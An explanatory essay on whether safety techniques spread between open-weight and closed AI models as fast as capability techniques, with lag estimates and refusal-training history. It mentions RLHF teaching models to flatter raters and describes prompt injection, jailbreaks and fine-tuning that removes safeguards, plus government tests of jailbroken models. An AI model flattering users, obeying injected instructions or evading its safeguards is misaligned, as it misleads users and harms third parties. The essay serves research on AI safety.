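# Do safety techniques spread between open-weight and closed AI models as capability techniques do?

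## What it means for a technique to cross between open and closed models

A language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, is one whose trained weights people can download, run and modify. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, has private weights, and people can use it only through the developer's own service or through hosts that the developer has licensed.

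Developers of open-weight and closed models borrow both capability and safety techniques from each other. Capability techniques are methods that developers adopt mainly to make a model more able or cheaper to train and run, and safety techniques are those they adopt mainly to prevent, reveal or trace harm from a model. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a November update to an international expert review (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), says that closed developers frequently adopt techniques and risk-mitigation practices from open-weight work, and that improvements in closed systems often inform open research. It gives no dates or counts for this. Whether safety techniques cross as readily as capability techniques matters because nobody can recall an open-weight model. If it is released without a safeguard, copies without that safeguard stay in circulation.

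### How developers build and release a model

Training has two main stages, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, and often images and audio, to give it broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In post-training, the developer refines the model and may train it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) or reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones (reinforcement learning). When the rewards come from people's ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

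Few people use a model on its own. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in which OpenAI combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Hosted access means that users send requests to a model or system on somebody else's servers, through a chat window or an API (a channel for requests from other software), without receiving the weights.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of openness: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a slightly different scale, with a separate level for models that customers may fine-tune through the developer's API, which lets them change how a model behaves without possessing it. People who download Llama 4 or DeepSeek-R1 get the weights but not the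 training data. BLOOM, from the BigScience research project, was released with its weights, data and code, but its licence restricts use. Models at the most open level of the report's scale have no such restrictions.

Most well-known open-weight models stop well short of that end, so "open source" is usually the wrong name for them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists both permissive licences, such as DeepSeek's, and custom ones that add revenue thresholds, branding rules or limits on use, and notes that courts have not tested many of these terms. For tracing a safety technique, the missing data is a more serious problem than the licences, because outsiders who cannot see the training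 data cannot check what the developer removed from it.

A model can also move along the scale, though only towards openness. The Chinese developer Z.AI gave vetted security partners controlled access to its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights last, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues describe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). (Z.AI wrote that framework jointly with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, so this is partly the company's account of itself.)

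### The safeguards, and where they sit

Refusal training teaches a model during post-training to decline harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Developers often add adversarial training, in which they attack the model themselves and then train it to resist those attacks. Attackers still find new prompts ("jailbreaks") that get past this training.

"Filtering" can mean two different things. A developer can remove hazardous material from the training data before the model learns from it. Whoever runs the model can also filter its inputs or outputs, typically with a guard model, a separate model that classifies them as allowed or not.

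Watermarking hides a mark in a model's output so that a detector can recognise the output as AI-generated. The mark is usually a slight bias in word choice for text and a faint pattern across the pixels for images. Developers can also mark the model's weights to identify copies of the model.

Safety evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, including under attack. They don't change the model directly, but a developer who sees a bad result may respond by adding safeguards, delaying the release or keeping the weights private.

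Model-level safeguards, such as refusal training and data filtering, shape the weights during training and are released with them. System-level safeguards, such as guard models, monitoring and account bans, operate around the model. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), an industry document, makes the same distinction. A closed developer can use both kinds. Someone who downloads an open-weight model receives whatever is in the files and decides what to add.

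The line between system-level and model-level techniques is blurred in places. An open-weight developer can publish a guard model alongside the main one, but whoever runs them decides whether to switch it on, so a system-level technique can be available for open models without being used. Tse and colleagues consider such add-ons trivial to bypass for anyone with the weights, but still expect them to prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated abusers. Watermarking can be done at either level. A closed provider can add the mark on its own servers as the output is generated, while an open-weight developer who wants the mark to stay with the model has to build it into the weights, where later fine-tuning may remove it. Model-level safeguards are not entirely secure behind an API either, since customers with fine-tuning access can sometimes override them.

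Comparing only the weights would leave out a great deal. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on Openness in Artificial Intelligence and AI Safety, reports a growing recognition that safety is at least as much a property of systems as of models. On that view, the fair comparison is between a closed service and an open-weight model as run by a particular host, and how the model is run varies between hosts.

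### Four meanings of "spread"

For a technique of this sort, "spread" can mean at least four things.

- **First adoption** is the earliest known use of the technique on one side, by any developer.
- **Adoption lag** is the time from its first known use on one side to its first known use on the other.
- **Coverage** is the range of harmful requests or outputs that the safeguard acts on.
- **Retention** is the share of modified or re-hosted models in which the original safeguard still works.

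First adoption is the easiest to establish but probably the least informative, since one developer's use of a technique in one model is weak evidence of whether others will use it. Coverage can be narrow even where adoption is complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that would refuse a harmful request in English but may comply with the same request in Swahili, which makes up little of the training data. Retention mostly concerns derivative models, which people make by further training, merging or compressing a released model. It can fall unintentionally. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through ordinary fine-tuning, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change.

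An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose that in the same month, a closed developer trains its model to refuse requests for help with forging passports and removes forgery manuals from its pre-training data. An open-weight developer copies the refusal training quickly, but only in English, and adopts the data filtering much later. A year after each adoption, a researcher tests 200 derivative models.

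| Invented figures | Refusal training | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag | 2 months | 20 months |
| Coverage, on 100 test requests in many languages | 30 | 80 |
| Retention, among 200 derivative models | 20 | 180 |

Judged by date alone, refusal training did far better. But if a safeguard that survives keeps its original coverage, the chance that it acts on a random test request in a random derivative model is 3% (0.30 × 0.10) for refusal training and 72% (0.80 × 0.90) for data filtering. However, the open side went 18 months longer without any data filtering, and the models released in those months are still available. Which technique "spread better" depends on whether the measure is how quickly it was first copied or how much protection exists at a given moment.

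Evaluations fit this scheme badly because they leave nothing in the weights for a derivative model to retain. For evaluations, retention can only mean that whoever modifies the model reruns the tests. Tse and colleagues want developers to rerun them after any material change, such as a change to the training data, the post-training methods or the model's use of tools.

### Why a matching score does not show a matching method

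Most published measurements of the gap between open and closed models are of performance lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average at about four months since January 2026. Performance lag is a poor substitute for adoption lag, because two developers can reach the same score with different techniques.

DeepSeek's reasoning models show how much evidence it can take to tell whether a technique has crossed between closed and open models. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. About ten weeks later, DeepSeek had a model that was said to match it. A commenter under the forum post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding* (2024) objected that outsiders still did not know whether the two models used the same core algorithm, and that rival models had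 often turned out narrower in practice than their benchmark results suggested. DeepSeek later published its recipe for R1, but that left open whether R1 had also learned from OpenAI's outputs. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a researcher named Tunstall could not rule this out completely, but thought that other labs' attempts to replicate the recipe showed it was probably good enough without those outputs.

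Safety scores can mislead in the same way. Imagine three models that each fail to help with 95% of harmful test requests. One has had refusal training, another never learned the dangerous material, and the third runs behind a guard model. A tester could not tell from the score alone which technique had crossed over. The models would behave differently once someone fine-tuned the first or ran the third without its guard.

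### Why the dates are biased

Adoption dates come from what developers disclose, and open and closed developers do not disclose equally. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they reveal about their practices. The five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones overall and in every domain. But openness and transparency are only loosely associated. IBM scored 95, while DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, both below the average of 41, although both publish weights. Stanford University (2025) therefore defines the two separately, calling a model open if its weights are public and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about what it does.

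The effect on measured lags is simple to work out. Let *L* be the true lag from the closed side to the open side. Let *c* be the delay between a closed developer's first use of a technique and public knowledge of it, and *o* the same delay for an open-weight developer. An outside observer then measures

*L* + *o* − *c*.

Suppose a closed developer starts filtering its training data in January but doesn't mention it until October, while an open-weight developer starts in July and announces it at once. The true lag is six months (*L* = 6, *o* = 0, *c* = 9), but the lag measured from public disclosures is minus three months, so the open-weight developer appears to have been first. For techniques that move from open to closed models, the error has the opposite sign. The measured lag is *L* + *c* − *o*, so closed developers appear to adopt techniques later than they do. If a closed developer never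 mentions the technique, it appears not to have crossed at all. A lack of public evidence that closed labs use a technique is therefore only weak evidence that they don't.

Outside testers could fill some of the gap, but they may not be free to publish what they learn. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relayed a report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some limits on disclosure are necessary for that reason but also make independent study harder.

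I would not expect the bias to be uniform across techniques.

Dates for refusal training are probably more reliable than dates for data filtering, because any user can notice a refusal, but nobody outside the company can see what it removed from a private dataset.

### Two techniques that are hard to classify

The comparison also requires distinguishing capability techniques from safety techniques. The definitions above do this by the developer's main purpose, which outsiders usually have to guess.

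RLHF is the standard example of a technique that is hard to classify as either safety or capability, because it made models both safer and more useful. Expert reviews treat it both ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a routine part of post-training, the stage that refines a model for its application, while Bengio and colleagues place it in the first layer of defence against undesired behaviour. RLHF can also make a model worse, since people tend to reward flattery and the model learns to flatter them.

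One proposal is to distinguish safety from capability by measurement instead of motive. *Safetywashing* (2024) analysed safety benchmarks across dozens of models and found that many correlate highly with general capability and training compute, so a developer could present an ordinary capability gain as a safety gain. The paper proposes that work should count as safety research only if its goals are empirically separable from general capability. This is a useful check on benchmarks, but it does not settle whether RLHF counts as a safety technique, because a correlation across models cannot show what a particular training method contributed to either score.

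It seems better to classify a technique by its use than by its algorithm. RLHF is a capability technique when raters reward clear and relevant answers, but it is refusal training when they reward the model for declining to help with a weapon. Both uses apply the same method to different data, so a developer can adopt RLHF without training the model to refuse. The date on which RLHF reached open-weight models therefore doesn't prove that refusal training arrived with it.

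Resistance to prompt injection is awkward for a different reason, because defences exist both in the model and in the system around it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) defines prompt injection as an attack in which an adversary hides malicious instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, a PDF or an email. A model sorting someone's inbox might then obey instructions in a stranger's email. Bengio and colleagues use the term more loosely, for inputs designed to circumvent safeguards, which would also include jailbreaks by the user. A provider can train the model to ignore injected instructions, and the developer of the surrounding system can limit what the model may do with its tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) treats the two defences as complementary, since training protects the model's reasoning and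 system controls protect the boundary between the model and its tools.

Resistance to prompt injection is a safety technique by the separability test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a public attack competition against 13 models, found that robustness depended more on model family and training methodology than on raw capability, so a developer cannot simply wait for more capable models to bring it. Commercially, though, it behaves like a capability technique, because it protects the customer, who has an obvious reason to pay for it, whereas refusal training often protects third parties and can annoy a customer who wanted an answer. If resistance to injection turned out to cross quickly between closed and open-weight developers, counting it together with refusal training would shorten the average lag for safety techniques, even though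 protection for third parties had crossed no faster.

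## How capability techniques spread, and how long they take

Leading open-weight models released in 2026 have mostly matched closed models that came out two to seven months earlier. Some individual capability techniques have spread between open and closed models just as fast, but their spread is harder to date because closed developers seldom explain how they train their models. A baseline for safety techniques should include both the time open-weight models take to match closed ones and the time individual techniques take to spread.

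### Computing the lag for one model

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights on date *D*, and the model scores *S* on some test. Its performance lag is

*D* − *T*,

where *T* is the earliest date on which a closed model had scored *S* or more.

Z.AI's GLM-5.2 is a convenient case because several testers examined it. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, for which it gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones that a data analyst might manage to ones that call for ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a lag of 131 days, or 4.3 months.

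GLM-5.2 was further behind on a longer exercise. AISI also runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One range has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on this range as Opus 4.5, which was released on 24 November 2025, a lag of 6.7 months. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges than tasks, and because a model can stall on a range either from a lack of hacking skill or from an inability to sustain a long plan.

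The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2, running the downloaded weights on its own servers. It switched off the system-level safeguards of the newest closed models in the comparison so that refusals would not hide what they could do. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), like AISI, found the model's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, but across all subjects found it closer to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched it with GPT-5.4, from March 2026, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a commercial composite of difficult benchmarks. Z.AI itself placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

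| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, by Z.AI's own account | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Commercial composite index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (UK) | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| Cyber benchmarks (US) | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| Benchmarks in all subjects (US) | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| Simulated network attack (UK) | Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

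The figures differ only because the tests differ, since the model and its release date are the same in every row. The smallest figure comes from the developer.

### Estimates across many models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it reported that open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed models on this index by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied widely. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B briefly matched the best closed model, while DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4.

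Epoch AI's four-month average, published in May 2026, covers January to May of that year. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the new figure lies well inside the old confidence interval and the older study averaged over levels of the index, while the newer one averaged over days.

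Estimates of the lag in hacking ability are somewhat higher. In July 2026, AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That range describes the best open-weight model on each kind of test. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 on the cyber range, although Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and was not the strongest closed model of its time. By the formula above, V4-Pro was at least seven months behind on that exercise.

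In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capability, using a version of its index restricted to security benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). They warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, concludes that the gap has "broadly held". Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new and better defended cyber ranges.

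The most recent general comparison is also from December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a single index for releases from May 2024 onwards, and started the clock when a closed model with the same score became publicly available. On the day their weights came out, the lags were:

- 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024)
- 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025)
- 95 days for Kimi K3 (July 2026)
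- 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026)
- 175 days for Amazon's Ergo (December 2026)

Ergo was the leading American open-weight model on this index and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading Chinese one, so the size of the open-weight lag depends on which country's models a reader is willing or allowed to use.

Two other estimates use different tests. On Epoch AI's test of spatial reasoning, in which models interpret photos of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models trailed closed models by about seven months. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found a lag of 4.4 months. The task length that closed models can handle has doubled every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. When the best closed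 model can do a twelve-hour task, the best open-weight model can do one of about seven hours.

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about when to stop the clock. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November, but 93 days on 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. An average taken over every day includes this waiting time. If a new leading open-weight model appears every *P* days, and each is *L* days behind when it appears, the daily average is

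*L* + *P*/2.

If each new leading open model is 90 days behind at release, and a new one appears every 60 days, the lag averaged over every day is 120 days. Two analysts could therefore report lags of three months and four months from the same data.

The same adjustment brings the cyber estimates closer together. Epoch AI counted up to October to get its estimate of six to seven months, but Lambert dates GLM-5.3 to August. Closed models first exceeded GLM-5.3's score in April, so the lag to August is about four months, at the low end of AISI's range.

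Analysts also disagree about what counts as catching up. Epoch AI leniently counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of resamplings of the benchmark data. Requiring a higher estimated score instead would raise the average lag for early 2026 from four months to six, a larger change than any trend in Epoch AI's figures.

The choice of benchmarks can matter even more. Estimates of how far a model lagged vary most for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. On the index that yaroslavvb used, it was 9.8 months behind, level with Claude 3 Opus. In SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up*, which scores models relative to the best of their own era, it roughly matched GPT-4o, then about seven months old. On Epoch AI's index of October 2025, the first closed models to exceed its score were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released three and a half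 months before it. An index built from today's hardest benchmarks separates older models poorly, since nearly all of them fail most of the questions. yaroslavvb acknowledges this, and had to exclude one small model from early 2024 that the index ranked above plainly stronger ones.

Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, than on public ones. Epoch AI says this may be because their developers tune harder for the public tests, in which case its four-month estimate is too low. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.AI claimed to have passed Opus 4.7, but CAISI rated GLM-5.2 significantly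 below even Opus 4.6 on its unpublished programming test.

Secrecy is probably not the whole explanation. The scores of strong and weak models can differ more on PortBench than on a test where every model scores above 70%. GLM-5.2 also did badly on ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It earned 21% of the available points, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

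ExploitBench also shows how an average can hide a missing ability. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when the US and UK institutes tested it in July 2026, it did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, on any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

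In September, five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could build complete exploits by itself, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could do the same. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but Epoch AI found something similar. In its tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, at roughly $1,000 each.

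Price, however, may make the practical lag shorter than the measured one. AISI gave all models the same allowance of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At advertised prices, a full run on the cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with a fixed budget could therefore make more attempts with the open-weight models.

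All of these estimates start from a closed model's release or announcement, when its developer may already have had it for months. They therefore measure how long the public waits for an open equivalent, which can be much shorter than the lag between the laboratories. The estimates don't show a steady trend. AISI found that the gap narrowed and then held, while Epoch AI's average rose slightly. For models released since 2025, most of the estimated lags are between three and seven months, with a few shorter or longer.

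### Dates for five techniques

Performance lag does not show which methods spread between open-weight and closed models. The spread of the five techniques below can be dated at least roughly, mostly from the papers and release notes of the people who used them.

**Reinforcement learning for reasoning** trains a model to work through a problem at length before answering. In DeepSeek's version, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the reasoning in the right attempts more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less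 likely.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** is a simpler way to train on people's preferences than the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which needs a separate reward model. The developer collects pairs of answers to a prompt *x*, a preferred one *y*₁ and a rejected one *y*₂, and minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(*y*₁|*x*)/π₀(*y*₁|*x*)) − log(π(*y*₂|*x*)/π₀(*y*₂|*x*)) ] ).

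Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

**FlashAttention** speeds up attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. The standard method writes a large table of token-to-token scores to the chip's slower memory. FlashAttention computes the table in small blocks that fit into fast memory and never stores the full table. The result is the same apart from rounding.

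**Mixture-of-experts** models contain many sub-networks ("experts") and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for instance, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. The developer gets much of the benefit of a large model at the running cost of a smaller one.

**Muon** is an optimizer, the rule that turns each batch of training errors into changes to the weights. It treats a layer's proposed change as a matrix and evens out its strength across directions, so that a few directions do not dominate.

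| Technique | First public description | First known open-weight use | First confirmed closed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | September 2024 (OpenAI's o1-preview, without the recipe) | January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) | September 2024 (o1-preview) |
| Direct preference optimization | May 2023 (Stanford researchers) | October 2023 (Hugging Face's Zephyr) | December 2024 (OpenAI's fine-tuning service) |
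| FlashAttention | May 2022 (Stanford-led paper) | By February 2023 (parts of it in Meta's LLaMA) | Not disclosed |
| Large mixture-of-experts models | January 2017 (Google researchers) | By December 2021 (Meta research models); December 2023 for wide use (Mixtral) | February 2024 (Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Muon | December 2024 (Keller Jordan's blog post) | February 2025 (Moonshot's Moonlight) | Not disclosed |

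Only reasoning looks like a clear case of a technique spreading from a closed model to an open-weight one, with a lag of 130 days, though the direction is less clear than the dates suggest. DeepSeek had already published the group-comparison algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, in a paper on mathematical reasoning that came with open weights. OpenAI announced that large-scale reinforcement learning had produced o1's reasoning, but did not explain how to do it. DeepSeek may have learned from OpenAI mainly that the approach was worth a large investment. Alibaba also released the weights of a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in November 2024, but did not publish a training recipe that would show when it used the technique.

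Researchers published DPO, FlashAttention and Muon openly, so open-weight and closed developers could adopt them without waiting for each other. Open-weight developers took about five months to put DPO into a released model (Zephyr), nine months for FlashAttention and two for Muon. The dates for closed developers are much less informative because of the disclosure bias described in the previous section. OpenAI offered DPO to customers fourteen months after Zephyr, but it may have tried the method internally long before. For FlashAttention, the best evidence from a closed developer is that OpenAI mentions using it in the documentation for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025.

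Mixture-of-experts is the exception to this quick spread. Almost five years passed between the Google paper and Meta's research models, and two more before Mixtral made the design popular among open-weight developers. Publishing the idea was not enough for it to spread quickly, because such models are difficult to train stably and need a lot of memory even though they use little computation per token.

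Two to nine months from publication to first open-weight use is therefore a reasonable benchmark for a successful capability technique, but it overstates how quickly capability techniques spread in general. All five techniques became well known because they worked. A fairer sample would include the many published methods that nobody adopted, for which the lag is open-ended. The comparison with safety techniques has to allow for this, since a safety technique that never spread between open-weight and closed models may have failed for the same reason as those methods.

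### The channels

Most of the techniques in the table spread through published papers. A paper can be enough when the method is short. DPO's loss fits on one line, and a team that already has preference data can try it within days. A publication is much less useful when it leaves out the recipe, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 did.

Code matters more when an idea is simple but hard to implement. Few developers could have written FlashAttention's chip-level routines from the paper, but its creators released a working version. In March 2023 the maintainers of PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, built it into the standard attention function. After that, developers could start using FlashAttention just by updating PyTorch, even if they hadn't decided to adopt it.

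Released weights show a model's design, since the files have to specify it for the model to run. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares ten architectures from January and February 2026 alone. Closed developers can read the same files, and nobody outside would know if they copied something. But weights show only the finished design, not how the model was trained. A rival can count the experts in Kimi K2, but Moonshot's choice of the Muon optimizer is known because Moonshot wrote about it.

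People also take methods with them when they change jobs. Two of Mistral's three founders had worked on LLaMA at Meta and the third came from Google DeepMind, and the company released Mixtral within a year of its founding. In the other direction, Keller Jordan joined OpenAI after developing Muon in public. Such moves probably transferred know-how between open and closed developers, but the transfers are rarely possible to date, because employees owe their former employers confidentiality and new employers have no reason to disclose what they learned.

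Unlike the other channels, distillation (training a model to imitate another model's outputs) can transfer an ability without the technique that produced it. Some of the short performance lags could therefore reflect copied behaviour rather than the spread of techniques.

Some capability techniques may not spread by any of these routes. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by running reinforcement learning directly on feedback from their users. A developer of open-weight models could read a full description of that method and still be unable to use it well, because people who run its models on their own machines send it no feedback.

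## Refusal training in open-weight models

Every main method of training refusals reached some open-weight model within five months of its first known use in a closed one, about as fast as successful capability techniques spread. Large developers of open-weight models took longer to adopt these methods, and the refusals they trained have gaps. For example, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 declines most requests that state a malicious purpose, but it will work on an exploit (code that turns a software flaw into an attack) if the request omits the purpose.

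### How developers train a model to refuse

The oldest method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt *x*, and the developer trains a reward model *r* to predict which one they will prefer:

P(rater prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂) = σ( *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂) ).

If the prompt *x* is a request for bomb-making instructions, and the reward model scores a refusal at 2 and an answer with the instructions at 0, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the refusal is σ(2) ≈ 0.88. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

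A single reward model has to trade off helpfulness against safety, because refusals are safe but give almost no help. Meta therefore trained two for Llama 2-Chat, one for each quality. The reward was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the answer scored below 0.15 for safety on a scale from 0 to 1, and the helpfulness score otherwise. An answer with a safety score of 0.1 therefore got a low reward even if it was very helpful.

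Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from December 2022, replaces most of the human ratings of harmful answers with written principles. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a principle, and rewrites it. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. The model then produces pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one in each pair that fits a principle better. The developer trains the reward model on these choices instead of human raters' choices. This is cheaper than paying people to read harmful text, and a developer can change the policy by editing the principles and repeating the process.

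Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, is a training method for models that reason before they answer. OpenAI gives a model a harmful request and the relevant part of its safety policy, and has the model reason about how the policy applies. A judge model discards poor examples. OpenAI then fine-tunes on the remaining reasoning and answers with the policy text deleted from the prompt, so that the model has to learn the policy's content instead of reading it. A final round of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a judge with access to the policy rates as compliant. Working through the reasons for a rule is meant to help the model apply it to requests unlike those in training.

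### When each method reached open-weight models

| Method | First known closed use | First known open-weight use | First known use by a large open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback on harmful requests | November 2022 (OpenAI's ChatGPT) | April 2023 (Stability AI's StableVicuna) | July 2023 (Meta's Llama 2-Chat) |
| Written principles | March 2023 (Anthropic's Claude) | May 2023 (Dromedary, from academic and IBM researchers) | June 2024 (Alibaba's Qwen2) |
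| Reasoning over a policy | December 2024 (OpenAI's o1) | April 2025 (STAR-1, from academic researchers) | August 2025 (OpenAI's gpt-oss) |

The lags to the first open-weight use are about five, two and four months, and the lags to the first use by a large developer are about eight, fifteen and eight months. Capability techniques took two to nine months from publication to a first open-weight use, so refusal training seems to have spread at an ordinary pace by that measure and somewhat slowly by first use at a large developer.

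The early adopters mostly worked from published material. StableVicuna's reward model used comparisons of harmless and harmful answers that Anthropic had released in April 2022. The Dromedary team wrote its own sixteen principles and applied them to Meta's LLaMA, and the STAR-1 team fine-tuned existing reasoning models on only a thousand examples. None of these projects needed as much computing power as pre-training a large model.

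Some of the dates are open to question. Anthropic was training research models to be harmless by April 2022, and StableVicuna is a year behind if we count from then. gpt-oss is a poor example of spread between developers, because OpenAI used its own method in its own open-weight model.

One developer's adoption of a safety technique is also weak evidence that another will adopt it. Two months after Llama 2-Chat, Mistral released an instruction-tuned version of its 7B model and stated that it had no moderation mechanisms. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 cites Constitutional AI, which Anthropic designed to make models harmless, but describes using it for capability, to improve the model's answers to general questions that have no checkable solution. A count of developers that cite the method would therefore include DeepSeek as an adopter, even though the citation doesn't show what V3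 refuses.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses

The most detailed public test of an open-weight model's refusals comes from CAISI, the US government institute whose capability results for GLM-5.2 appear in the previous section. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with offensive hacking, including planning attacks, building malicious code, sabotage and evading defences. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many hacking tasks are also legitimate security work and refusals would be hard to score if the purpose were unclear.

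GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on each model and kept the one that worked best. Even with that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 complied with only a small share of the requests, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. The loss of detail matters because a jailbroken model can appear to comply while giving an attacker nothing useful.

An earlier Chinese open-weight model did worse. In September 2025 the same institute reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models it used for comparison. Together, the two results show that an open-weight developer could train much stronger refusals nine months later, though they don't show one company improving because they come from different developers.

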